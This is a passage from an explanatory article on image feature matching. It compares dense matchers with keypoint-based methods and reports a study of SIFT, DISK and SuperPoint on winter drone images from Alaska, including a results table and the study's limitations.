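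Dense matchers estimate a match for every pixel instead of using keypoints. In *Cross-View Feature Matching*, Du, Lu and colleagues (2026) report a score of 62.8 on MegaDepth for RoMa v2, compared with 49.9 for LightGlue and 31.7 for nearest neighbours, both with SuperPoint keypoints. However, dense matching is much slower, and LoMa scored higher than RoMa v2 on HardMatch. Du and colleagues list the trade-off between geometric precision and semantic invariance as an open problem. For example, features that match a sketch of a church with a photograph of it must ignore much of the fine detail used to locate a point to the exact pixel.

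### Arctic drone images

Most learned matchers train on photographs of cities, landmarks and rooms. In *Evaluating Classical and Deep Keypoint Detectors for SfM Reconstruction*, presented in July 2026, Sansoterra, Lenzano and colleagues tested three methods on winter drone images from Alaska. DISK is a learned detector and descriptor that, like DaD, uses reinforcement learning.

| | SIFT | DISK | SuperPoint |
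|---|---|---|---|
| Long sequence: images placed, of 151 | 151 | 97 | 97 |
| Matched points | 95,817 | 63,472 | 51,320 |
| Reprojection error, pixels | 1.27 | 1.34 | 1.44 |
| Difficult sequence: images placed, of 56 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Matched points | 98 | 811 | 544 |
| Reprojection error, pixels | 0.94 | 1.31 | 1.33 |

SIFT was clearly better on the long sequence, which shows roads and buildings. Part of its lead may come from detecting more points, about 495,000 compared with 240,000 for DISK and 160,000 for SuperPoint. However, 19% of SIFT's points were matched, compared with 26% of DISK's and 32% of SuperPoint's.

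On the difficult sequence, which had no clear roads or buildings, SIFT failed almost completely. Its low reprojection error there is misleading because it covers only the few points that remained. The learned methods did better but still left out at least 48 of the 56 images.

Sansoterra and colleagues did not retrain the learned methods on aerial or winter images, and they used reconstruction software that, they note, was developed around features like SIFT's. Both choices favour SIFT, though they match the situation of someone using standard software on an unusual landscape without training data for it.
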